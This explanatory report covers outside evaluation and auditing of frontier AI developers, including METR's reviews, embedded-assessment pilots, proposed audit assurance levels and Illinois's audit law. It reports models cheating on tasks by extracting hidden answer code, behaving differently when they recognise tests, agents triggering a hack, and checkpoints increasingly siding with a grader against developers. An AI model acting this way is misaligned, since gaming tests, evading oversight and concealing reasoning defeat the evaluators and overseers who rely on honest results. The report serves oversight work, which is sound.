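| AI research | Automates or dramatically speeds up the work of large, top research teams in key fields, including AI | **High:** is worth a capable mid-career engineer to every researcher. **Critical:** fully automates AI research, or makes a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Substantially speeds up AI progress, or fully automates any AI research team's work at similar cost |
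| Other | Could carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | None | Can manipulate people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings |

A model could cross one company's threshold and stay below another's. Most of the thresholds also depend on words like "significantly", "meaningful" and "severe", which two careful people could apply differently to the same test results. OpenAI's "a fifth of the time" is more precise, but it's hard to measure until the speed-up has happened.

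### Testing GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in which it considered, among other things, whether the model met the Critical threshold for AI research. OpenAI gave METR grey-box access, which included API access to the final model and to a "railfree" version, apparently one without some of the usual restrictions. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering), and OpenAI answered a questionnaire about risk.

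METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it can complete half the time. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. On one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on what METR did with the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
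|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the tests' reliable range |

METR didn't consider any of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model fell short of the Critical threshold, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared. The conclusion may well be right, but it relies partly on evidence from the company under evaluation.

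METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve the published text. METR understood informally that the teams would check only for confidential information, and it says the review did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight that the public could rely on.

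### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR (2026) had ten business days of API access for its test of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, published in September. METR also spent about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, on a much deeper study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research.

Anthropic provided METR with test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute, internal surveys and figures on how much each team used AI. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees and met often with two of Anthropic's best-informed researchers. Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive and kept some topics out of the interviews. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of what it saw.

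The main finding was that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), as measured by an index that combines many benchmarks. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and thought that AI's help with research probably accounted for most of the current speed-up. Users of Anthropic's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. This estimate may be so much higher than 1.9 because people overrate their own gains, and because even very productive engineers can spend days waiting for an experiment to finish.

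METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact anything in it that wasn't public. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the missing material. Readers therefore know roughly how much they have to take on trust, but they can't check the reasoning.

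Buck uses the term "evidence-laundering", without meaning it as an insult, for the way an evaluator turns private facts into a conclusion it can share. This may be the only way to learn anything about commercially sensitive work, and it also makes the evaluator's reputation a large part of the evidence.

METR also disagreed with Anthropic about a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. After reading the later assessment, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that Anthropic seemed to have also crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Anthropic promised to publish its own analysis. Because the company wrote the threshold and decides whether it has crossed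 it, METR can argue in public but can't make the safeguards apply.

### What more access adds

If a model fails to plan a cyberattack in a black-box test, the evaluator may not know whether it lacked the ability, held back, or needed better tools. Reading the chain of thought can help distinguish these cases, and testing a version that doesn't refuse requests can show what the model would do for someone who got around its safeguards.

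Access to internal models and records can also change evaluators' conclusions about the pace of AI progress. Anthropic's unreleased models make it very hard to argue that progress jumped once and then continued at its old rate, though Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at the public models could argue this. METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, and their view of what might slow further progress changed several times as they received more detailed data.

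Evaluators who review a company's documents can find weak reasoning that they would miss by only testing the model. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research in ways that led to catastrophe. The argument relied partly on a survey of staff who used the model. METR found that the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to support much, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including METR's own tests.

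Incomplete records can also mislead outside evaluators. In 2026 autonomous agents running on OpenAI's models set off a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI let METR and Redwood investigate. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, the investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They had noticed gaps in the data, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit.

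Nobody has run the same evaluation with and without deep access, so these cases can't show how often more access changes a conclusion. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that a million documents can be as useless to an auditor as none. He thinks auditors mainly need access to people who can explain what matters.

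### When a model behaves differently in tests

Suppose a test would catch a dangerous model 80% of the time. If the model recognises the test half the time and behaves well whenever it does, the test will catch it only 40% of the time. Its chance of passing rises from 20% to 60%, so a pass is much weaker evidence of safety.

Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, gave frontier models the same tasks while changing the apparent identity of the user, Krywko reports. The models' behaviour differed little on average, but they tended to answer more cautiously and reason at greater length when the user appeared to work for an AI lab. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they recognised the user, but newer ones no longer do, which makes the change in behaviour harder to spot.

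METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often reasoned about being in an evaluation, but was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved openly. If OpenAI's monitoring caught the model cheating and hiding mistakes, the monitoring would plausibly catch worse behaviour too. A better-behaved successor could be more worrying, because it might have learned to avoid detection. METR says a traditional test before release can't establish whether it has, because an evaluator would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

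Chiodo's solution is to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that this won't reveal new problems before they happen. An auditor probably needs both to sample behaviour this way and to test for problems in advance, but the developer usually holds the records of real use.

### Which criteria get tested

These engagements focus on catastrophic risk. For GPT-5, OpenAI's outside testers covered long autonomous tasks, deception, attempts to escape oversight, laboratory planning and cyberattacks. An employer would learn very little from such tests about whether the model treats job applicants fairly.

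Outside researchers also study social impact, but mostly after release and without the developer's help. Reuel and colleagues found that third parties covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance fairly well, but couldn't supply information that only developers have. Developers' reporting on bias and environmental impact has declined over time, and developers said in interviews that such disclosures often get low priority unless customers or regulators want them. Bringing in more safety evaluators won't fill this gap unless someone asks them to assess social impact.

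The science of evaluation is also weak in places. Anka Reuel, the study's lead author, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that researchers still can't effectively evaluate even the simplest AI, and that moving from single models to groups of agents adds many more sources of variation.

### Being invited back

Evaluators have told Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, that they tread carefully because they hope the companies will invite them again. She said in Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that this made her wonder what evaluators were avoiding saying.

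In at least one documented case, this concern influenced a report. METR and Redwood acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents shaped their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redacting the Hugging Face report. They also edited its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. They stood by their findings and said that, apart from the redactions, nothing important to their conclusions was removed. They deserve credit for disclosing this, but readers can't tell how the report would have differed without that worry.

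Unlike Gujarat's auditors, METR doesn't depend on fees from the companies it checks, but it would still lose much of its work if they refused it access. A common fund for assessments, which Tech Policy Press proposed in 2025 and Anthropic has since endorsed in principle, would reduce the pressure on evaluators that do charge. The fund wouldn't help with access unless someone other than the developer also chose the evaluator. Buck notes that Redwood is less exposed than most because it relies little on official relationships with developers.

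Evaluators' one other source of leverage is to give a company a poor mark when it refuses access. But this can backfire. When AI Lab Watch, a rating project, marked Google down on security because the company had disclosed so little, some Google DeepMind staff considered the ratings less credible.

### AEF-1 and the September letter

The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group for evaluators, has written a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, goes through its rules on conflicts of interest and finds gaps in each:

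- **Employment:** the standard checks for employment ties, but misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers.
- **Ownership:** an evaluator must disclose that a competitor of the audited company owns part of it, but nothing expressly bars a competitor from controlling it.
- **Personal ties:** the rules are lenient about family, friends and colleagues.
- **Donors:** people who fund an evaluator can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.
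- **Future access:** the standard can't stop a company from using the next invitation to influence the current report.

Bak-Coleman describes a hypothetical evaluator whose sister runs the company under review and makes the evaluator a generous job offer halfway through. The evaluator's father has invested in the company and also funds the evaluation. A more tightly drafted code for evaluators could prevent most of these conflicts of interest. But very strict rules on past employment could exclude many of the people who understand frontier models, because they learned about them at the companies that build them. And however it is drafted, a code for evaluators can't oblige a developer to invite a critic back.

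The forum's open letter of 18 September 2026 therefore addresses the developers. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Six days before the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a slower pace of AI development and offered to embed outside evaluators in the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar pledge.

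AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) calls for every frontier developer to embed evaluators with full editorial control. No frontier company should own or govern an evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make any reward depend on its findings. Each developer should admit several organisations with different expertise and let them report where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff. Evaluators should also be able to publish their methods, findings and terms of access. The signatories want evaluators to have the same access as a company's own safety staff, and protection from retaliation. Protection from retaliation comes closest to addressing the problem of future access, but retaliation would be hard to prove if a company chose a different evaluator next time.

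### Why developers set limits

Developers worry most about trade secrets. According to Reuters, they fear that embedded evaluators could carry proprietary information to rivals, and have discussed having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two labs at once. Reuters' sources said that in early October both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control. Anthropic says this doesn't describe all its discussions. It says that evaluators it has worked with before control their own conclusions and what they publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI says it redacts confidential information but doesn't seek to approve full reports.

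Anthropic also gives a safety reason for the redactions in METR's report. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, conceded that they make the report harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster, and so worsen the risk METR was concerned about (quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). This is a serious argument, but it applies more to recipes for faster training than to evidence about whether a threshold has been crossed, and the same chart can contain both. Anthropic also benefits commercially from the redactions, and outsiders can't judge whether it removed more than safety required.

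The Frontier Model Forum notes that repeating a company's full set of tests takes a lot of staff time and computing, so assessors more often repeat only results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. It says third parties can confirm that a developer's own tests and reasoning are sound, check the conclusions using different methods, or supply expertise and capacity that the developer lacks. It sees this work as complementing internal safety work rather than replacing it.

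That is a reasonable account of what helps a developer make better decisions. It is less suited to members of the public who want to know whether to believe the developer, because it lets the company decide the timing and depth of each assessment. The third use is closer to consultancy than to auditing.

### The pilots of November 2026

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of models. All four will work on alignment (whether models do what people intend) or on the safeguards around it. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares it to contract work. Mowshowitz also argues that the programme as a whole falls short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access.

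Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. The team will examine whether training encourages models to subvert human control, whether tests can provoke this behaviour, whether it happens in internal use, and whether anyone would notice the reasoning behind it. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

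Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests, due to start in early December. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the staff who take part. These staff can read raw chains of thought and test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce will publish which access requests OpenAI refused and will describe its working conditions using AEF-1.

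The agreement bars Transluce from publishing results about internal-only models. This restriction is significant because some of the most important evidence in METR's study of Anthropic came from unreleased models. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive an unredacted report and can hear disputes about access and redactions. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

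## The proposal for four levels of audit assurance

METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic and a few days of queries through an API both count as outside evaluation, but they justify very different amounts of confidence. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make the difference explicit. They range from AAL-1, at which an audit can catch obvious mistakes by a cooperative company, to AAL-4, at which it should catch a company determined to cheat.

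### Who is behind the proposal

Miles Brundage worked on policy at OpenAI for seven years and left in October 2024. He and 47 co-authors published the paper in January 2026, as he launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), an American non-profit. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, reported that AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff and two years of work. AVERI is a think tank and doesn't plan to sell audits, though it runs pilots.

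Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* lists the organization's funders as Halcyon Futures, Fathom, Coefficient Giving, the Good Forever Foundation, Sympatico Ventures, the AI Underwriting Company, Geoff Ralston, Craig Falls, and several current and former employees of frontier AI companies. None provides a majority of the money. AVERI does not take money from frontier AI companies or their executives, but it accepts free use of the companies' models.

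At least one funder could profit if audits become common. The AI Underwriting Company sells insurance against AI risks and writes standards that auditors could check its customers against.

### Why audit the whole company

An auditor can be right about the model she tested and wrong about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four kinds:

- **Portfolio blindness:** The auditor finds the company's best-known chatbot well controlled. Meanwhile, the company's researchers use an internal model with much wider permissions, which she never sees.
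- **Configuration drift:** The auditor tests an agent that can only read files. A month later the company gives it a tool for deleting them. The model hasn't changed, but her findings are out of date.
- **Non-compositional safety:** A model refuses a harmful request in a chat window, but carries it out when other software feeds it the same job as a series of innocent-looking steps.
- **Boundary mismatch:** The company protects its public API well and its stored model weights badly. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of the API's safeguards.

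The third error can also make a company look worse than it is, since strong controls can keep a model with worrying abilities fairly safe.

To avoid these errors, the auditor would examine the company's models and systems, its computing hardware, and its governance, meaning who makes safety decisions and how. A gap in the records of what the chips were doing could be a sign of an undisclosed model. Interviews about governance help the auditor decide how far to trust the other evidence. For example, if staff say they routinely skip a release check, a signed checklist is weak evidence that the check was done.

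The proposal covers only companies that train frontier models or substantially extend them, and mainly those that keep their weights private. It does not cover an employer that buys a hiring tool. Brundage and colleagues argue that checking the developer helps everyone who builds on its models, and that nobody can fully trust an audit of a downstream product unless the underlying model has also been audited. That is fair, but a hiring tool built on a well-audited model can still be biased, so it would need its own audit.

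### Which risks count

The auditor would look at four categories of risk:

1. **Intentional misuse**, such as cyberattacks, weapons development and fraud.
2. **Unintended behaviour** that could plausibly cause large-scale harm, from an agent that permanently deletes critical files to a loss of human control.
3. **Information security**, including theft of model weights, leaks of customer data and sabotage of a model.
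4. **Emergent social phenomena**, such as emotional dependence on chatbots, psychosis linked to AI and encouragement of self-harm.

The categories cover safety thoroughly, but they cover reliability only where a failure could be serious, so an agent whose answers vary slightly from week to week would pass. For social impact, they include privacy and harm to vulnerable users but don't list unequal treatment of groups, environmental harm or the working conditions of data labellers.

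Brundage and colleagues deliberately leave out structural effects on society, such as economic upheaval, greater vulnerability to power cuts, or people losing analytical skills because they rely on AI. They don't object to someone auditing these effects, but they chose risks that an auditor can trace to one company's actions. That limit makes sense for lost skills, which no auditor could attribute to a single developer, but it doesn't explain why they don't address electricity use or data labour, where the developer makes the decisions and has the records.

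As a check, they compared their categories with the latest 300 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. The categories covered every incident that involved frontier AI and did very significant harm. This gives some reassurance that the categories cover sudden harms, but slow changes rarely produce an incident that someone can log.

The fourth category, emergent social phenomena, also has few criteria to audit against. The Californian and New York laws on frontier AI don't address these phenomena, and company policies and the EU's Code of Practice address them only in part. An auditor who found that a chatbot made lonely users more dependent on it might have no written requirement to hold the company to.

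### The four levels

| | AAL-1: limited | AAL-2: moderate | AAL-3: high | AAL-4: very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Duration** | A few weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
| **Auditor access** | API access to several versions of a model, its reasoning and some documents | Grey-box access, samples of logs and training data, interviews across departments | White-box access to all models, and authority to examine anything | Full access, tamper-evident logs, inspections at short notice |
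| **Methods** | Private tests for dangerous abilities, limited attempts to break safeguards | Repeating some of the company's own tests, extensive attacks, checking that customers get the model the auditor tested | Constant monitoring, study of model internals, review of major decisions as they happen | Verification of hardware, several independent teams, rewards for whistleblowers |
| **Can detect** | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, glaring gaps in safeguards | Negligence, cherry-picked results, policies that staff ignore | Most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |
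| **Can't detect** | Abilities that take skill to draw out, any intentional concealment | Problems in areas not sampled, undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud | Sabotaged monitoring or hardware, collusion between several parties | Tricks unknown to the people who designed the checks |
| **Who audits** | One organisation or a small team | Accredited organisations with specialist subcontractors | Several accredited auditors, answerable to an oversight body | Accredited auditors, probably with government involvement |
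| **Estimated cost** | $300,000 to $600,000 | About $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
| **Forecast of readiness** | Already possible | Early to mid-2026 | Possibly early 2027 | Possibly late 2027 |

The levels measure the auditor's confidence in the findings, so a high level doesn't mean that a company is safe. In an AAL-3 audit, an auditor could conclude with great confidence that a company's safeguards are terrible. A company that advertised "an AAL-3 audit" without saying what the auditor found would tell customers very little.

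The biggest step is from AAL-2 to AAL-3, because at the upper two levels the auditor looks for fraud as well as errors. At the lower two, she assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving her. Brundage and colleagues concede that AAL-1 wouldn't qualify as an audit in some other industries, but they include it because it is still better than a company's own account of itself.

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for every frontier company and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leaders. A leader might be any company that, within the past year, had a system less than three months behind the best. They call the cost estimates very uncertain.

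### One claim at four levels

Suppose a company claims that it has done no large training run without telling its auditor.

At AAL-1, the company signs a statement about its training, and the auditor tests the models it shows her. She has no way to find a model the company has hidden, so she can report only that she relied on the company's word.

At AAL-2, the auditor also sees records of how the company allocated its computing power, reads samples of training logs and interviews staff in several departments. An engineer might mention a project missing from the records. But the company could still hide a training run in a part of the business she didn't sample.

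At AAL-3, the auditor tries to account for all the computing the company could have done. Suppose the company's chips could have performed 10²⁷ operations in a quarter, and she can verify what 96% of that capacity was doing. The other 4% is 4 × 10²⁵ operations, four times the EU's threshold for a model with systemic risk. Those chips may have been idle or under repair, but she can't rule out a hidden run of 10²⁵ operations unless the unexplained share is below 1%. She also has to add up the unexplained capacity across quarters, because a company could spread a run over a year, and she has to know about any chips it rents elsewhere.

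At AAL-4, the auditor no longer trusts the monitoring equipment. The chips produce signed records of what they ran, and inspectors take some of the chips apart to look for tampering. Separate teams repeat the checks, other teams try to fool the verification system, and employees can earn a reward for reporting computing that doesn't appear in the accounts. Brundage and colleagues envision this level for uses such as an agreement between the United States and China, in which each side would expect the other to cheat if it could.

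Giving auditors more access lets them check more but increases the risk that confidential information will leak, a trade-off familiar from arms control. One possible solution is a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets a company prove a statement about private data without revealing the data. For example, a company could prove that it trained a model as it described while keeping the training data secret. The method still takes too much computing to use on large models.

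### Independence, payment and expiry

Under the proposal, a lead auditor can't directly own shares in the company being audited. Other team members can if they disclose the shares. This is a compromise, because many people who understand frontier AI own shares in the companies that build it, and excluding all of them could leave too few auditors. People who recently worked for a frontier company can take narrow technical jobs as subcontractors but can't lead the audit.

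Accountants often treat a client as a threat to an audit firm's independence once it provides more than 10% or 15% of the firm's fees. An AI auditor would need at least seven equally large clients to keep each one below 15%, and that many frontier companies may not be willing to hire the same firm. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that audit firms could take on other kinds of work.

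The proposal would also make the auditor's payment independent of the result. At AAL-3 and above, someone other than the audited company would have to pay. The money could come from insurers, corporate customers, a regulator-managed pool or an industry levy. Insurers have a good reason to want accurate audits, since they pay when things go wrong. But an insurer's losses stop at the policy limit, so it has less reason to care about a catastrophe whose damage would far exceed that limit.

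The paper doesn't choose among these, though it calls for progress by the end of 2026. In August, Brundage suggested pooled funding or a rule that "auditees can pay but not select" their auditor, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The second idea is close to what Gujarat does now.

Under the proposal, if a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should assume that the missing evidence is unfavourable. The board gets the full report, and the public gets a summary with the auditor's statement that it is fair. An arbitrator settles disputes about redactions, whereas in METR's study of Anthropic, the company made the final decision.

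An audit's conclusions would hold only under stated conditions, such as a particular model version and set of safeguards. After a material change, the certificate would drop to a lower level or carry a warning until the auditor had reviewed the change. Auditors would examine governance once or twice a year, check training runs and releases as they happen, and use automated tests to monitor the public API's behaviour continuously.

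There is no agreed definition of a material change. Counting every small update would mean the certificate was almost never valid, while counting only new models would bring back the problem of configuration drift.

### Auditing the auditors

Individual auditors would earn a basic accreditation and could add specialities such as biosecurity. People without accreditation could still do limited technical work, which would let academics help while they trained.

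A non-profit modelled on the PCAOB would oversee the auditors. It would set standards subject to government approval, repeat some audits with the same access the original auditors had, and fine bad auditors or take away their accreditation. Many of its board members would come from outside both AI and auditing, and several governments could have the power to appoint and remove them. Until such a body exists, Brundage expects AVERI to apply softer pressure. He regards AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, as a "bronze standard" and wants a more demanding gold standard.

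Auditors might also need legal protection. A small firm that earns $500,000 from an audit could be sued over a report that cuts a company's value by billions, so it might reasonably turn down the riskiest companies, which need auditing most. The paper recommends a limited "safe harbor" for auditors who act in good faith and follow best practice. If the protection were too broad, nobody would be responsible for harm that a careless auditor missed.

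### A frontier that moves

The paper defines the frontier as AI within a year of the best, so the bar rises as AI improves, while the EU's compute threshold stays fixed until someone changes it.

Suppose the best system scored 100 on some broad index last December and the best now scores 120. Every system that scores at least 100 is in scope. If progress had been slow and the best now scored 103, probably far fewer systems would be in scope. A slowdown would therefore shrink the group of companies that need audits, even if their models were no safer.

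This definition accounts for gains in efficiency and inference-time computing that a compute threshold misses. But a company can't know in advance whether it will be covered, because that depends on its competitors. A model can also leave the group just because others have improved, even if it is still as useful to a terrorist. And a specialised biology model might never enter the group, however dangerous it is, because it would do badly on general tests. Brundage and colleagues suggest adding separate thresholds for particular dangers.

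### Would it work?

The most serious risk is that audits turn into box-ticking. The paper raises the same concern and recommends that auditors be free to choose their own methods and follow up on surprises. That would improve the testing, but auditors would still need adequate standards to test against. Existing laws mostly require a company to have a safety policy but specify little about its contents, so a company with vague policies could pass even an excellent audit of whether it follows them.

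An audit also can't force a company to fix anything. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology argues that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour without other tools (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026). The proposal by Brundage and colleagues relies partly on pressure from customers, insurers and investors. A hospital could refuse to buy an unaudited model, or an insurer could charge more to cover one. This pressure is weak against a company that sells little or nothing, and Brundage and colleagues accept that governments may have to require audits, starting with the systems they buy.

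The paper estimates that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI at the end of 2025. Kahn notes that AI companies often hire such people away with better offers. To address the shortage, Brundage proposes assembling mixed teams from accounting firms, security testers, safety non-profits and universities. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, set a stricter standard, telling Krywko that an audit team has to match the development team role for role because auditors can't assess work that none of them understands.

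At the higher levels, an auditor who spends years inside a company may come to see things its way. Chiodo worries about auditors who go to Friday drinks with the staff and then have to criticise their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls embedding auditors a recipe for "cultural capture". At AAL-3 the lead auditor stays for several years. The paper adds an oversight body and other auditors as a check, but it doesn't set a maximum term, whereas Gujarat had one even under its old system.

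Audits would cost small companies a larger share of their revenue. A $1 million audit would take 0.01% of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion a year, and 10% for one that earns $10 million. Brundage and colleagues admit that some small companies might give up on a product because of the cost. According to Broadband Breakfast, a September paper that Bogen co-wrote warns of "regulatory moats", rules that protect big companies from new competitors. The relative definition of the frontier reduces this problem because few small companies are within a year of the best, but those few are the most likely to challenge the leaders.

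### The double-blind pilot

AVERI's main practical test so far addressed a narrow problem. An evaluator who tests a model through its developer's API has to send the developer her questions, which the developer could then train on. The alternative is to give the evaluator the model's weights, which developers almost never do.

In the summer of 2026, AVERI and Google DeepMind used a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, explain that Google couldn't see the questions and the evaluator couldn't see the weights. It worked roughly like this:

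1. Each side submitted its code, and both approved what the enclave would run.
2. Each side could hide secret parts of its code, but the hidden parts could use only commands from an approved list, none of which could send data out.
3. The hardware confirmed that it was running the approved code.
4. The encrypted questions and weights went in, and only AVERI could decrypt the answers.

The questions came from an unused set belonging to MLCommons, a group that publishes AI benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second evaluation with its own questions. An earlier trial in 2024 had used public test data and GPT-2, an old public model, so neither side had confidential material at risk, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. OpenMined made the software for both trials.

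The method added less than 5% to the computing needed, and most of the effort went into legal agreements and reviewing code. But MINT Research lists several weaknesses. Some of Google's code was too complex to inspect or restrict as planned, which AVERI knew and accepted. Google's own services also confirmed the hardware check, so an evaluator who suspected Google of cheating would still have to trust Google. That is tolerable at AAL-1 but would defeat the purpose of AAL-4.

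The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the cheapest in a family that was already about a year old. Isaac and colleagues call it "frontier class", but it very probably doesn't meet the paper's definition of that term. It also fitted on one chip, while the largest models need many. AVERI gave its results to Google in confidence, and nobody published a safety score. The pilot is good evidence that evaluators can keep their questions secret, which matters a great deal for tests involving cyberattacks or weapons. It didn't cover governance, internal models or training.

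### Looking inside training

In July 2026, Apollo Research argued that even a thorough test of a finished model can come too late. A model might begin to scheme partway through training, then learn to hide it before anyone outside sees it. According to MINT Research, Apollo wants outsiders to have access to intermediate versions of the model, to the training data and the model's behaviour during training, and to records of how the developer reacted to warning signs.

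The third may be the most valuable. A developer that sees alarming reasoning might add training examples with nicer reasoning, which is reasonable to do once. After many rounds, the developer may have unintentionally taught the model to conceal its thinking.

Apollo has tried the first kind of access on versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. In a scenario about breaking a promise, an earlier version sided with the grader against the developer's wishes 40% of the time, and a later version did so 87% of the time. This is only one scenario, and Apollo had given the models extra training for the experiment, but the result shows that behaviour can change a lot during a run, which an auditor who sees only the last version would miss.

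An AAL-1 auditor may test several versions of a model, and an AAL-2 auditor sees samples of the logs and data, but auditors don't review training decisions as the company makes them until AAL-3. Current practice is similarly limited. When METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face hack, the scope they had agreed with OpenAI excluded how the agents' behaviour arose in training.

### The forecasts so far

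The forecast for AAL-2 was early to mid-2026, provided that people invested in standard methods and in ways to protect trade secrets. METR's study of Anthropic comes closest to AAL-2, with a length, compute records and staff interviews that all fit the description. But it ended in late October and examined only the speed-up in research, while an AAL-2 audit would also cover the company's safeguards and whether staff follow its policies. Apollo's four-month project inside OpenAI is similarly long and narrow. On this evidence, parts of AAL-2 arrived a few months late, and a full audit at that level has yet to appear.

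METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol looks more like AAL-1, because it used API access and a questionnaire. The paper had already counted METR's earlier review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits.

In January 2026, the paper described AAL-3 as very difficult at best and AAL-4 as infeasible, but forecast that AAL-3 would be possible by early 2027 if large investments began soon. The forecast is about when the methods will be ready, so it could come true before any company agrees to such an audit. The technical work is still far from finished, since the next goal for the secure enclave is to run a model across several connected machines. The terms companies set are even further from what AAL-3 requires. An AAL-3 auditor could examine any system they chose, whereas Anthropic excluded some topics from METR's interviews.

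## Illinois: a yearly outside audit required by law

From January 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year, whereas METR and Apollo Research have worked inside frontier companies only with the companies' permission. The bill, SB 315, passed the state House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5, according to MeriTalk, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois is the third state to regulate the safety practices of large AI developers, after California and New York, and the first to require independent audits.

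The three laws follow the same template, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out. All of them apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and all reserve their strictest duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They differ mainly in these respects:

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
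| **In force** | January 2026 | 2027 | January 2027 |
| **Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident** | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| **Maximum fine** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| **Outside audit** | None | None | Yearly from January 2028 |

### Which companies and which risks

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets its compute threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's, and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. For example, training a model with one trillion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10²⁵ operations by the usual rule of thumb, just below the threshold. If the developer then uses another 1.5 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, the total reaches 1.05 × 10²⁶ and the law applies.

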